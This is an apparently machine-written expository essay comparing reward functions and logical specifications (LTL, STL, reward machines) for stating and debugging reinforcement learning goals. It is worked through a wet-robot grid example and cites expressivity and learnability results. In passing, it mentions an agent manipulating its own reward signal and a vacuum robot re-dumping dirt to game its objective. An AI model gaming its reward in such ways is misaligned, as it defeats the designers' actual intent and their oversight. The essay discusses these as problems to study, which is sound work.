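# Logical specifications and reward functions as ways to inspect and debug what a learned system is trying to do

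## The claim, and the two ways of writing down a goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer chooses the reward, and training produces the behaviour. When the behaviour is wrong, someone has to work out what goal the agent is in effect pursuing and change it. This requires a written description of the goal, and the two main notations are reward functions and logical specifications. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. A logical specification is a formula, meaning, for example, "never touch lava, and eventually reach the charger", that classifies whole courses of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable.

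Some researchers hold that formulas are easier for people to inspect and debug than numbers are. The idea is appealing but has little support. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) complain in *STL* that writers on formal methods (the use of mathematics to specify and check computer systems) often assert it and rarely test it.

### Goals as numbers

Most of this research models an agent as acting step by step in a Markov decision process (MDP). Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, build an MDP from a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a transition function $P(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ giving a number for that transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy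 is its rule for choosing actions, often a neural network. Training looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of the return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A utility function is a more general notion than a reward function. It is any numerical scale that ranks outcomes or whole histories. In reinforcement learning, the return serves as the utility function. The kind of reward described above is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Earlier events affect it only if the state records them.

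Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function under which the observed behaviour of a person or machine would be close to optimal. Kasenberg's blog post *AI Ethics* (2017) gives two reasons for preferring IRL to plain imitation. Demonstrations may not cover every situation, and the learner may have a different body from the demonstrator, such as one with wheels instead of legs.

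### Goals as formulas

Formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, such as "the robot is wet". Each run of the system produces a trace, which is the sequence of states or of the facts true in each state. Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins propositions with the usual connectives (∧ for and, ∨ for or, ¬ for not, → for if-then) and adds four operators about time. The traces below list the facts true at successive steps, and the last entry repeats forever because LTL applies to infinite traces.

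| Formula | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X charge | at the next step, the robot charges | wet; charge | charge; wet |
| G ¬lava | now and at every later step, no lava | wet; wet; dry | wet; lava; dry |
| F charge | now or at some later step, the robot charges | wet; wet; charge | wet; wet; wet |
| ¬charge U dry | at some step the robot is dry, and it does not charge before then | wet; dry; charge | wet; charge; dry |

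The until operator (U) requires its second part to come true eventually, so a robot that stays wet for ever and never charges breaks the formula for "don't charge until you're dry", even though it would seem to obey the English instruction. Kasenberg and colleagues state this requirement explicitly. An earlier paper from the same group, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, explains U only as the first part being true until the second holds, which leaves open whether the second part must ever hold.

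Signal temporal logic (STL) is a relative of LTL for numerical signals. *RTAMT* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool, describes its syntax as very close to LTL's, with numerical thresholds and time intervals added. A typical threshold, from *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026), is gap ≥ 6. Suppose the gap between two vehicles, read once a second, goes 9, 8, 7, 5, while the speed of the rear vehicle goes 4, 2, 0, 0. Then:

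- $G_{[0,2]}(gap \geq 6)$, "always from second 0 to second 2", holds, and $G_{[0,3]}(gap \geq 6)$ fails on the last reading.
- $F_{[0,3]}(gap < 6)$, "at least once from second 0 to second 3", holds because of that same reading.
- $(gap \geq 6)\ U_{[0,3]}\ (speed = 0)$ holds, since the rear vehicle stops at second 2 and the gap is wide enough up to then.

STL also defines robustness, a graded version of true and false that measures roughly how much the signal would have to change to change whether the formula holds. The first formula has a robustness of 1, the smallest margin in the interval (7 − 6). The version that runs to second 3 has a robustness of −1.

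A specification is a set of acceptable traces. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines it this way and treats membership of the set as a reward, with 1 for a trace inside it and 0 for a trace outside. A formula is therefore also a utility function, though a very coarse one over whole histories, so the two notations are closer than they look. In practice, a reward function assigns a number to each step and adds the numbers up, whereas a formula applies to the whole trace and can be split into clauses. A designer can also write the same set as an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as it reads the trace. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) uses this form for a task of avoiding lava and eventually recharging.

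### A wet robot in both notations

The task below simplifies one that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use. A robot starts out wet on a grid that contains lava. The charger is 4 steps away by the direct route, or 7 by way of a dryer. The designer wants the robot to dry off before it charges.

The designer writes a reward function that gives +10 for charging, which ends the run, and −1 for every step. Without discounting, charging while wet returns 10 − 4 = 6 and drying first returns 10 − 7 = 3, so a well-trained agent charges while wet.

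As a formula, with *dry* meaning that the robot is no longer wet, the designer writes:

$$G(\neg lava)\ \wedge\ F(charge)\ \wedge\ G(wet \rightarrow (\neg charge\ U\ dry))$$

The 4-step run has the trace wet; wet; wet; wet; wet and charge. It satisfies the first clause because it never touches lava, and the second because it reaches the charger. It breaks the third clause, G(wet → (¬charge U dry)), from step 0. The robot is wet at that step, so it must not charge until it is dry, but it charges at step 4 without ever having been dry. The 7-step run satisfies all three clauses.

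Reading the reward function one entry at a time does little to help the designer find the fault, since +10 for charging and −1 per step both look sensible. The problem shows up when the designer adds up the returns of the two routes and compares them. Checking the bad run against the full formula locates the fault more specifically, by identifying the clause the run violates and the step where the violation begins.

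That comparison slightly favours the formula, because it assumes the designer had already thought of the clause about drying. Suppose instead that an algorithm infers a formula from watching the robot charge while wet. It might well return G(¬lava) ∧ F(charge), which describes the behaviour accurately. The fault is now an omission, and the designer has to notice that the formula doesn't mention water, just as they would with the reward function.

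The two forms differ most in how the designer repairs them. The formula needs only the missing clause, while the reward function needs a penalty for charging while wet, and the designer has to choose its size. A penalty of 4 lowers the wet run's return to 2, which is enough to make the robot dry off first on this map. If the dryer is moved so that the detour takes 5 extra steps, drying first returns 1, and the robot charges wet again. The same penalty also fails on the original map with a discount factor of 0.9, since the wet run is then worth about 0.9 and the dry run about 0.1, assuming the +10 arrives on the last step.

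Making the penalty very large works as long as there is a dryer to go to. With a penalty of 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and no dryer, charging wet on the direct route is worth about −69 and wandering for ever is worth −10, so the robot never charges. The formula also fails on such a map, because no run satisfies it. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, handles clashes between formulas by giving each one a numerical weight and minimising the weighted violations, which means the designer is again choosing numbers.

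The simplified task favours rewards in one respect: it includes wetness in the state, so a Markov reward can penalise charging while wet. In the original version, the robot senses only the colour of its tile, and whether it is wet depends on its history.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim began as an objection to a proposal about value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a survey behind an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) doubted that anyone could write down the values of an agent acting across many domains. They argued that nobody knows how to write a utility function covering an entire body of law, for example, and that a literal rendering of the law would work badly anyway, because legislators write for people who apply it flexibly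 and already share its background values. They also warned that a very capable agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning might manipulate its own reward signal. So they proposed research into systems that learn values, and suggested that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "may offer a viable approach".

This is a modest position. The survey gives IRL as one example among several and also calls for more work on formal verification. The reasoning supports learning goals instead of writing them by hand. It doesn't favour numerical rewards over formulas, because an algorithm can learn a formula too.

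In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) objected to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on grounds of accountability. They argued that people judge a robot working among them not only by its movements but also by what it meant to do, why, under which norm, and what it would have done in other circumstances. A robot standing in a queue should be able to explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work, but a preference inferred from watching other people queue provides neither explanation. Arnold and colleagues found no inherent way in IRL to identify and change the rules or values behind an action, and they called its training "difficult to retrace and troubleshoot".

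Arnold and colleagues illustrate the point with a shop. An agent can pay 30 dollars for a trinket worth 60 to it, or walk out without paying and risk a penalty of 100. Leaving aside a small charge for each step, buying nets 30 and stealing nets 60 − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of being caught, so stealing is the better option whenever *p* is below 0.3. An IRL system that learns from an agent that steals for this reason learns to steal too. Arnold and colleagues grant that this is a hazard of learning from observation in general. A formula inferred from a thief's behavior would have the same problem at first. They object to IRL because its opacity makes it hard to correct what the system has learned by other means, such as talking to the robot. With explicit norms, someone could add "never leave with goods you have not paid for". They also proved, on a small MDP, that Markov rewards cannot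 capture some norms at all.

They wanted a hybrid in which the system stores its norms as logical statements, and reinforcement learning maximises reward among only those actions that satisfy the norms as far as possible. In their example of a 3 × 3 grid with two goal squares, one statement forbidding the easier goal is enough to send the learner to the other. They agreed that having programmers write every norm by hand would be intractable, so they looked to spoken instruction and to algorithms that infer automata from examples.

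The paper offers arguments and illustrations, but reports no trial in which people trace a fault through a learned reward function and then through a formula. Its case that formulas are easier to correct therefore rests on the plausible idea that statements are easier to check than numbers.

Kasenberg and Scheutz then proposed a method that starts from demonstrated behaviour, as IRL does, but searches for a short LTL formula instead of a reward function. The formula should fit the demonstrations better than it fits random behaviour. Kasenberg argues in a blog post that a reward function is a relation between numbers and other numbers, which a person worried about a robot has to make sense of. He would rather the robot learned principles that a person could examine and easily judge.

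Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, at Berkeley and SRI International, reached a similar position in the same year while working on an engineering problem, how to learn sub-tasks separately and combine them safely. They took the lava-and-charger task without the water, learned a reward for it with a standard IRL method, and got an agent that behaved correctly with a discount factor of 0.69. Then they removed one charging tile. With the same reward and discount factor, the best-scoring path now ran through the lava. This is only one bug on one grid, and they say a different discount factor could avoid it, but someone would have to know to look for one.

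New versions of this argument continue to appear. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), an algorithm learned an automaton from 1,000 traces of a robot visiting a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order but preferably the shipwreck first, while avoiding coral. When the experimenters moved the fish into the robot's path, a planner using the same automaton produced a sensible new route. The paper counts this as an advantage over learning a policy, which depends heavily on its environment. It is an advantage, but advocates of IRL claim the same one over imitation, so portability alone does not distinguish formulas from rewards. The numerical view remains the default. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes, IRL and the main methods for training language models on human preferences all assume that a reward or utility function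 models those preferences well.

### Three things people call the goal

"The system's goal" can mean the goal the designer wrote, the goal that best describes the behaviour, or something inside the system that represents a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives each of these a name. The base objective is the criterion that training optimises, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The behavioural objective is what the system appears to optimise, or more formally, the objective that a perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method would recover. A mesa-objective is the criterion the trained system uses to score possible outputs or plans, and it exists only if the system itself searches through them.

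Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things give the same values throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may go to either a door or a red object.

Almost anything can be said to have a behavioural objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap arguably has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The wet robot's written goal is the reward of +10 and −1, and a fair description of its behaviour is "reach the charger quickly and avoid lava". But the robot may contain only a table of which way to move from each square.

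An inferred formula describes behaviour, and so does a reward function inferred by IRL. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this. They compare inferring a norm to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and they argue that an inferred norm can be useful even when the agent holds no norm. That seems right for prediction, but it isn't enough for debugging, because editing a description of the agent doesn't change the agent. If a designer adds the clause about drying to a formula inferred from a trained robot, the robot still charges wet until somebody retrains it or makes it plan from the new formula. In the hybrid design, the formula is the written goal that the agent acts on, so editing it changes what the agent does.

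### Verification and validation

Russell and colleagues separate two questions that a designer can ask about a written goal. The first, verification, is "Did I build the system right?", meaning whether the system meets its specification. The second, validation (they call it validity), is "Did I build the right system?" Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It can dump the same dirt and clean it up again all day. The robot passes verification but fails validation, because the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

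The wet robot passes verification against G(¬lava) ∧ F(charge) but fails once the clause about drying is added. Deciding whether to include that clause, and whether to exempt a robot with an almost empty battery, is a matter of validation. No proof can settle these questions, because there is no formal statement of what people want to check the formula against. Russell and colleagues add that in ordinary software, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. Formulas have a clear advantage in verification, where a machine can do the checking. The claim that people can inspect a formula and see that it is wrong is mostly about validation, where the advantage is much less obvious.

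### The claim in four premises

Stated in full, the claim needs four things to be true. Each has a counterpart for rewards.

| Premise about formulas | Matching premise about rewards |
|---|---|
| A formula can state the goal. | A reward function, in practice usually a Markov one, can state the goal. |
| An algorithm can recover the right formula from behaviour. | IRL can recover the right reward function from behaviour. |
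| People who read the formula understand correctly which behaviour it allows. | People who read the reward function understand correctly which behaviour it favours. |
| A designer can fix a fault in the formula by changing one part and leaving the rest alone. | A designer can fix a fault in the reward function by changing one term and leaving the rest alone. |

Not every use of a formula needs all four premises. Designers who write their own formulas don't need to recover them from behaviour, though somebody still has to read what they wrote. The claim is comparative, so it could hold even if formulas do poorly on a premise, provided that rewards do worse. Settling it therefore requires evidence about rewards as well as formulas.

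The wet robot's formula is easy on the reader, with three short clauses whose propositions are all ordinary words. Formulas that algorithms infer from data can look quite different. Siu and colleagues reproduce one from the literature, which they describe as a simple case:

$$(\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\neg\phi_1 \wedge \phi_3)$$

Here $\phi_1$ is $G_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69)$, $\phi_2$ is $G_{[473,490]}(v_y \geq 3.31)$ and $\phi_3$ is $F_{[473,491]}(y < 10.54)$. The rule has a precise meaning, and anyone who knows STL can translate it into English. It is harder to tell whether it is the right rule. In the paper's own experiment, people judging STL specifications were correct less than half the time.

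Local repair has the firmest basis of the four, at least for formulas made of clauses joined by "and". Every run that such a formula rules out stays ruled out when a clause is added. Adding a term to a reward function gives no such guarantee, because the new term can reverse the ranking of any two runs that collect different amounts of it. However, a new clause in a formula can also rule out runs that the designer wanted to keep, or all of them, as on the map without a dryer.

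## What each form can express

People can inspect a goal only if the notation can express it, and neither logical formulas nor reward functions can express everything a designer might want. Markov rewards cannot express some ordinary rules about the order of events, and a formula cannot rank one acceptable run above another.

### A rule that no Markov reward singles out

Arnold and colleagues built their counterexample to rewards from an MDP with three states, which are easiest to picture as left, middle and right. From the left state and from the right state the agent can only move to the middle. In the middle it chooses between going left and going right. Two norms apply. After being on the left, the agent must pass through the middle to the right, and after being on the right, it must pass through the middle and not return to the right. In LTL:

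$$G(left \rightarrow X(middle \wedge X\,right))\ \wedge\ G(right \rightarrow X(middle \wedge X\,\neg right))$$

The only run from the left state that satisfies the specification is left, middle, right, middle, left, middle, right and so on. The correct action in the middle state therefore alternates between moving right and moving left.

A stationary, deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. Every finite MDP with a discounted Markov reward has at least one optimal policy of this kind, because the reward the agent can still get from a state doesn't depend on how it got there. An action that is best on one visit is therefore best on every visit. In this MDP, such a policy always goes left or always goes right from the middle state, and both break the norms. Arnold and colleagues conclude that no reward function captures the norm-abiding behaviour.

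They put the failure rate of any such policy at half, but half is only the minimum. An agent that goes right with probability $x$ fails on a share $x^2 + (1-x)^2$ of its visits to the middle in the long run, which equals half only if the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin. An agent that always goes right gets its first visit correct and every later one wrong, and an agent that always goes left is wrong every time.

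The conclusion, however, is too strong as worded. If the reward is 0 for every transition, every policy returns 0, so the alternating policy is optimal, along with all the others. The theorem guarantees that some optimal policy is stationary, but other optimal policies may not be. The proof does show that no Markov reward makes *only* norm-abiding behaviour optimal.

If alternating is optimal in this MDP, then going left and going right must both be optimal in the middle state. The agent has no other choices to make, so every policy is optimal. An IRL method could therefore explain the alternating agent perfectly only by describing it as indifferent between left and right.

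### One bit of memory

The obstacle disappears if the agent remembers which side it last visited. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for going right after the left state and 1 for going left after the right state, which makes alternating the only optimal behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating has a return of about 4.7, compared with about 2.4 for tossing a coin, 0.9 for always going right and 0 for always going left.

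A reward machine generalises this repair. It is an automaton that follows the run and changes the reward as it goes. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for moving between them as the environment changes, and a separate reward function for each machine state. An ordinary Markov reward is a reward machine with only one state. The alternating norm needs two:

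| Machine state | Pays 1 when the agent | Changes when the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Came from left (start) | goes from the middle to the right | enters the right state |
| Came from right | goes from the middle to the left | enters the left state |

The agent has to see the machine's state as well as its own, or it still can't alternate. Planning with an LTL formula also requires extra state. The planner that Kasenberg and colleagues use turns the formula into an automaton and plans over pairs of environment and automaton states. Once a reward has a machine attached, the two notations store the same history in much the same way, and a person inspecting either one can read an automaton.

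Arnold and colleagues anticipated the repair, which they call "moral splitting", but objected that the extra memory has to come from outside IRL. Kasenberg and colleagues add that designers cannot foresee every fact about the past that some future norm will make relevant, and that a state recording the whole history never occurs twice, which leaves nothing to generalise from. Inferring a formula yields both the norm and the automaton. They concede that other methods could learn the memory and the reward together, perhaps with recurrent neural networks, though people would find the result harder to interpret, and that their own method needs someone to supply the right propositions.

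The experiment by Kasenberg and colleagues supports this argument less than it appears to. A simulated care robot should give care if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. Inverse reinforcement learning received 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and in all 500 trials the resulting policy acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute these errors to the Markov property, since the state leaves out the patient's current preference.

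But the state includes whether the robot gave care at the previous step, and the robot can use that as its memory. It only has to obey a signal when one arrives and otherwise repeat its last action. This policy is stationary, and from the first signal onwards it never breaks the norm. A Markov reward of 1 for each step that follows this policy makes it the only optimal one.

The IRL method in the experiment could not find that reward, because it assigned one number to each of the six states regardless of the action taken there. The robot's action affects only the care entry in the next state, so under any such reward the same action is best in all six states. The learner can do no better than always caring or never caring, and either is wrong about half the time. The failure comes from the choice of reward features, since a Markov reward over states and actions can express this norm.

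The formula for the same norm is also flawed. If a patient consents and never changes their mind, the formula is false however well the robot behaves, because *until* requires its second part to come true eventually. This flaw doesn't show up in the simulation, because signals of consent and of withdrawal both keep arriving.

### How far the limits on rewards extend

If the goal is a single stationary, deterministic policy, a Markov reward can always express it in the sense of making that policy optimal, for example by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this standard too easy to meet. Training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

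In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of runs of a fixed length. They proved that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward can express in some environments. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states record only position. Four policies are acceptable, one per direction, and no Markov reward ranks exactly those four above all the rest. In another example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state, but either pairing is acceptable. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the policies that repeat an action are also optimal.

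These results assume finite environments, deterministic policies and rewards, and a fixed discount factor. They also depend on what the state contains. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the reward has to be Markov in the same state space that defines the environment. If the state also includes the last direction of travel, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction expresses the task in the grid example.

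Abel and colleagues also show that, for any finite environment, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a Markov reward can express a given goal, and can construct one if so. When the goal is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then solves a system of linear inequalities to find a reward under which the acceptable policies score highest. A designer who knows the environment exactly could use this to check whether a goal is expressible before training anything. In randomly generated environments, typically with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues found that in nearly every setting they tried, some of the randomly chosen goals were inexpressible. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed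 more from one another.

Another of their theorems, which matters more for debugging, is that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate look at three families of goals that people do want, and require the reward to rank all policies correctly:

- **Several objectives at once.** A single Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum. It cannot express strict priorities, where the second reward matters only between policies that tie on the first, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that already agree. Nor can it express "maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold", again with degenerate exceptions.
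- **Caution about risk.** Someone may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by bending the utility scale so that extra gains count for less. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can bend the returns of the first in this way across all conceivable runs. Rescaling the returns and shifting them by a constant are the only changes that keep the runs in the same order. In one particular environment, where many of those runs cannot occur, bending may be possible.
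- **What the agent could do.** "Always be able to return to the start" concerns possibilities and not just what happens. For any one known environment some Markov reward expresses it, but no single reward does so in every environment.

Skalse and Abate note that LTL cannot express the third kind of goal either, because an LTL formula concerns only what happens along a single run. Other temporal logics, such as computation tree logic, can express many such goals.

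The hybrid that Arnold and colleagues wanted puts norms strictly before reward, so in general no single Markov reward ranks policies the same way.

### The two notations side by side

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms for stating a goal, including Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. LTL and Markov rewards are incomparable, meaning that each can produce rankings the other cannot. The same is true of LTL and reward machines.

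Subramani and colleagues prove that a tiny change to a policy can make its value jump under LTL, but can only change it slightly under a Markov reward or a reward machine. Suppose an agent walks beside lava forever. If its probability of slipping in is exactly 0 at each step, it satisfies G¬lava ("never touch lava") with certainty. If that probability is one in a million, the agent will almost surely touch lava eventually, so the probability of satisfying the formula falls from 1 to 0. A discounted reward barely changes, because most of the slips come so late that they are heavily discounted.

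In theory, an all-or-nothing logical formula suits a rule like "never touch lava". But over an endless run, it gives the same lowest score to every policy that occasionally slips, so it doesn't help a designer compare two imperfect robots.

LTL is also limited, because a run either satisfies a formula or does not. In a deterministic environment, one formula therefore cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order. In the wet robot example, a designer would probably rank drying off and charging in 7 steps above doing so in 20, and both above falling into lava, but the formula accepts the first two runs equally. In the experiment with the shipwreck and the fish, a formula that accepts both orders cannot express the preference for the shipwreck first.

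Neither notation can express some goals. An LTL objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying a formula, so it cannot express "charge successfully at least half the time, and anything above that makes no difference". Subramani and colleagues show that no objective that averages a score over runs can express such a threshold, and LTL and discounted-reward objectives both average in this way.

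Their comparison covers only stationary policies, so it excludes the obedient agent in the three-state example, whose policy isn't stationary. They report, however, that many of their results also hold for agents with memory. They don't settle which of the more expressive formalisms are practical to use.

Alur and colleagues prove that some LTL formulas can't be translated into a discounted reward machine on the original environment, even though reward machines have memory, if the translation must meet two conditions. It can't depend on the transition probabilities, because a learning agent doesn't know them, and every policy that is optimal under the reward machine must also maximise the chance of satisfying the formula.

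*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) addresses the limits of rewards by giving the agent several numbers per step instead of one. A policy is acceptable if it reaches a minimum on each. Any set of deterministic policies can be specified with a reward of this kind. A list of minimums that must all hold is much like a list of clauses joined by "and", which is another sign that the two notations converge as designers fix their defects.

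### Stating a goal and learning it

A formula can state a goal that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied agents that start out not knowing the transition probabilities. They proved that such an agent can reach a nearly optimal policy for an LTL formula with high probability, within a number of steps calculable in advance from the size of the environment and the accuracy required, if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula.

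"Charge within 20 steps" meets the condition, but F(charge) does not, because a robot that hasn't charged yet might still do so. G(¬lava) also fails it, because a robot that has avoided lava so far might still step in it. Alur and colleagues independently reached the same negative result for both kinds of goal.

The proof turns on rare events. Imagine two environments with the same two actions. In one environment the first action leads to the goal with probability $p$ and the second leads to a trap with probability $p$; in the other they are swapped. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent tries again. Until the agent sees one of the rare transitions, it can only guess. To be right with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at least

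$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For 90% confidence that comes to about 160 samples when $p$ is 1 in 100, and about 16,000 when it is 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows $p$ beforehand, so no fixed number is safe. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on examples of this kind, and the algorithms did need more samples as $p$ shrank.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to the distant future. An event that takes thousands of steps to arrive hardly affects the return, so a learner's errors about it matter little. Designers who use LTL can similarly reduce the importance of distant events by putting a deadline in the formula or using a softened version of LTL in which later steps count for less. Alternatively, they can keep the formula and supply a minimum transition probability, if they know one. The theorem concerns guarantees over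 every possible environment, so an algorithm may still do well in a particular one. But if designers soften the formula before training, the formula a person inspects may differ slightly from the goal the agent learns.

### The price of charging wet

The wet robot shows what the theorem about several environments means for someone maintaining a reward. Say that drying off adds $d$ steps to the 4-step direct route, and that the penalty for charging wet is $k$. Without discounting, drying first returns $6 - d$ and charging wet returns $6 - k$, so the robot dries off only if $k$ is greater than $d$. The penalty has to exceed 3 on the original map and 8 if the detour takes 8 extra steps, while the clause about drying stays the same on both maps. Discounting raises the thresholds:

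| Extra steps needed to dry off | Penalty needed without discounting | Penalty needed with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 3 | more than about 5.1 |
| 8 | more than 8 | more than about 10.8 |
| any number | no fixed penalty is enough | 19 |

Walking for ever reduces the total reward by only 10 at this discount factor, so once the penalty reaches 19 the robot will go any distance to a dryer. But above 19 it wanders for ever if the map has no dryer, just as it did with the penalty of 100. Below 19 it will charge wet when it has to, but also when the dryer is far enough away. No penalty makes the robot both dry off first, however far the dryer is, and charge anyway if there is no dryer. Changing the reward for charging or the amount subtracted per step only moves the threshold.

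In practice, a numerical penalty may still be enough. With a penalty of 18, the robot will take up to 27 extra steps to reach a dryer, and will charge wet when there isn't one. Without discounting, any penalty larger than the longest possible detour has the same effect, because wandering forever loses more reward than any penalty. A designer who knows the size of the building can therefore write an adequate reward, but can't tell that it is adequate just by looking at the number 18. They have to do the calculation, and redo it whenever someone changes the discount factor.

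The formula avoids the calculation, but it gives the robot no guidance on the map without a dryer. The robot cannot satisfy the clause about drying there, so every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the whole formula. A robot that only maximises this probability has no reason to prefer charging wet to wandering for ever, or to prefer either of those to walking into the lava. The reward function, despite its faults, still ranks these runs.

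### Adding degrees and priorities to formulas

The usual replies keep the formulas and add a way of ranking the runs that break them.

Strict priorities need the least arithmetic. Suppose the designer ranks the three clauses in the order lava, charging, drying, and the robot maximises its chance of satisfying each one without reducing its chance of satisfying those above it. The robot then dries off before charging whenever it can reach a dryer, however far away, and charges wet if there is none. No single penalty produced this behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that learning algorithms for strict priorities already exist.

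Strict priorities are inflexible because even a tiny gain in the higher clause outweighs any loss in the lower one. Charging outranks drying, so if the route past the dryer carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck and the direct route carries none, the robot always charges wet. To prevent this, the designer has to set a number for how much risk of never charging to accept in exchange for being dry.

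Weights, like those in Kasenberg's method for conflicting norms, make such numbers explicit. They also require a measure of how badly a run violates a formula. Kasenberg and colleagues use the smallest number of steps that one would have to delete from the run for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later deletions counting for less. Under the rule "never charge while wet", one would have to delete five steps from a run in which a robot charges while wet for five steps, but only two if it does so for two.

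The measure can still fail to capture what the designer cares about. The original drying clause requires the robot to become dry eventually. On the map without a dryer, nothing short of deleting the whole run would satisfy it, so the measure is the same for a robot that charges while wet and one that waits. Rewriting the clause as "never charge while wet" fixes this, but someone first has to notice the difference between two versions that look almost the same in English.

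STL's robustness is a graded score with no explicit weights. When clauses are joined by "and", the overall score is the lowest clause score. Suppose a vehicle keeps its gap 1 metre above the required minimum and its speed 3 metres per second below the limit. The robustness is 1, and driving more slowly doesn't improve it. If the designer measures the gap in centimetres, the gap clause scores 100, and the speed clause sets the result at 3. The choice of units therefore weights the clauses implicitly, which a reader is less likely to notice than explicit weights.

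### Duties that begin with a violation

Many rules apply only after someone has broken another rule. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations: do not damage the car, but if you do, leave a note. Suppose charging no longer ends the wet robot's run, and the designer wants it never to charge while wet but to sound an alarm at the next step if it ever does. The natural LTL version is:

$$G\,\neg(wet \wedge charge)\ \wedge\ G((wet \wedge charge) \rightarrow X\,alarm)$$

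The second clause adds nothing, because any run that satisfies the first contains no wet charging and so satisfies the second too. Any run that breaks the first clause makes the whole formula false, with or without an alarm. Training a robot to satisfy the formula therefore gives it no incentive to sound the alarm, although a person reading the clauses would probably expect it to.

A reward function can express this easily. The designer subtracts 10 for charging wet and another 5 if no alarm follows. Formulas can do as well if the designer keeps the two clauses as separate norms and scores each violation separately, since a robot that charges wet and sounds the alarm then breaks one norm instead of two. If the norms are strictly ranked, the alarm matters as soon as the robot can't avoid the first violation. If they are weighted instead, the designer also has to make the penalty for skipping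 the alarm larger than whatever the robot loses by sounding it.

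## Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward or the formula

Even when a notation can express a goal, many reward functions and formulas usually fit the same behaviour. Some of these candidates are written differently but always favour the same behaviour, while others agree on everything the observer has seen but favour different behaviour in a new building. Differences in how a reward is written can also confuse designers who wrote it themselves, because a table of rewards can look nothing like the behaviour it favours.

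### Reward tables that mislead

Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and hence every return, by the same positive number, so the ranking of runs stays the same. The wet robot would behave identically with +1,000 for charging and −100 per step. A penalty of 100 can therefore be judged large or small only relative to the other rewards.

Potential shaping is harder to spot. It gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for each step as follows:

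$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

States that end the run must have a potential of 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show what happens when these changes add up along a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

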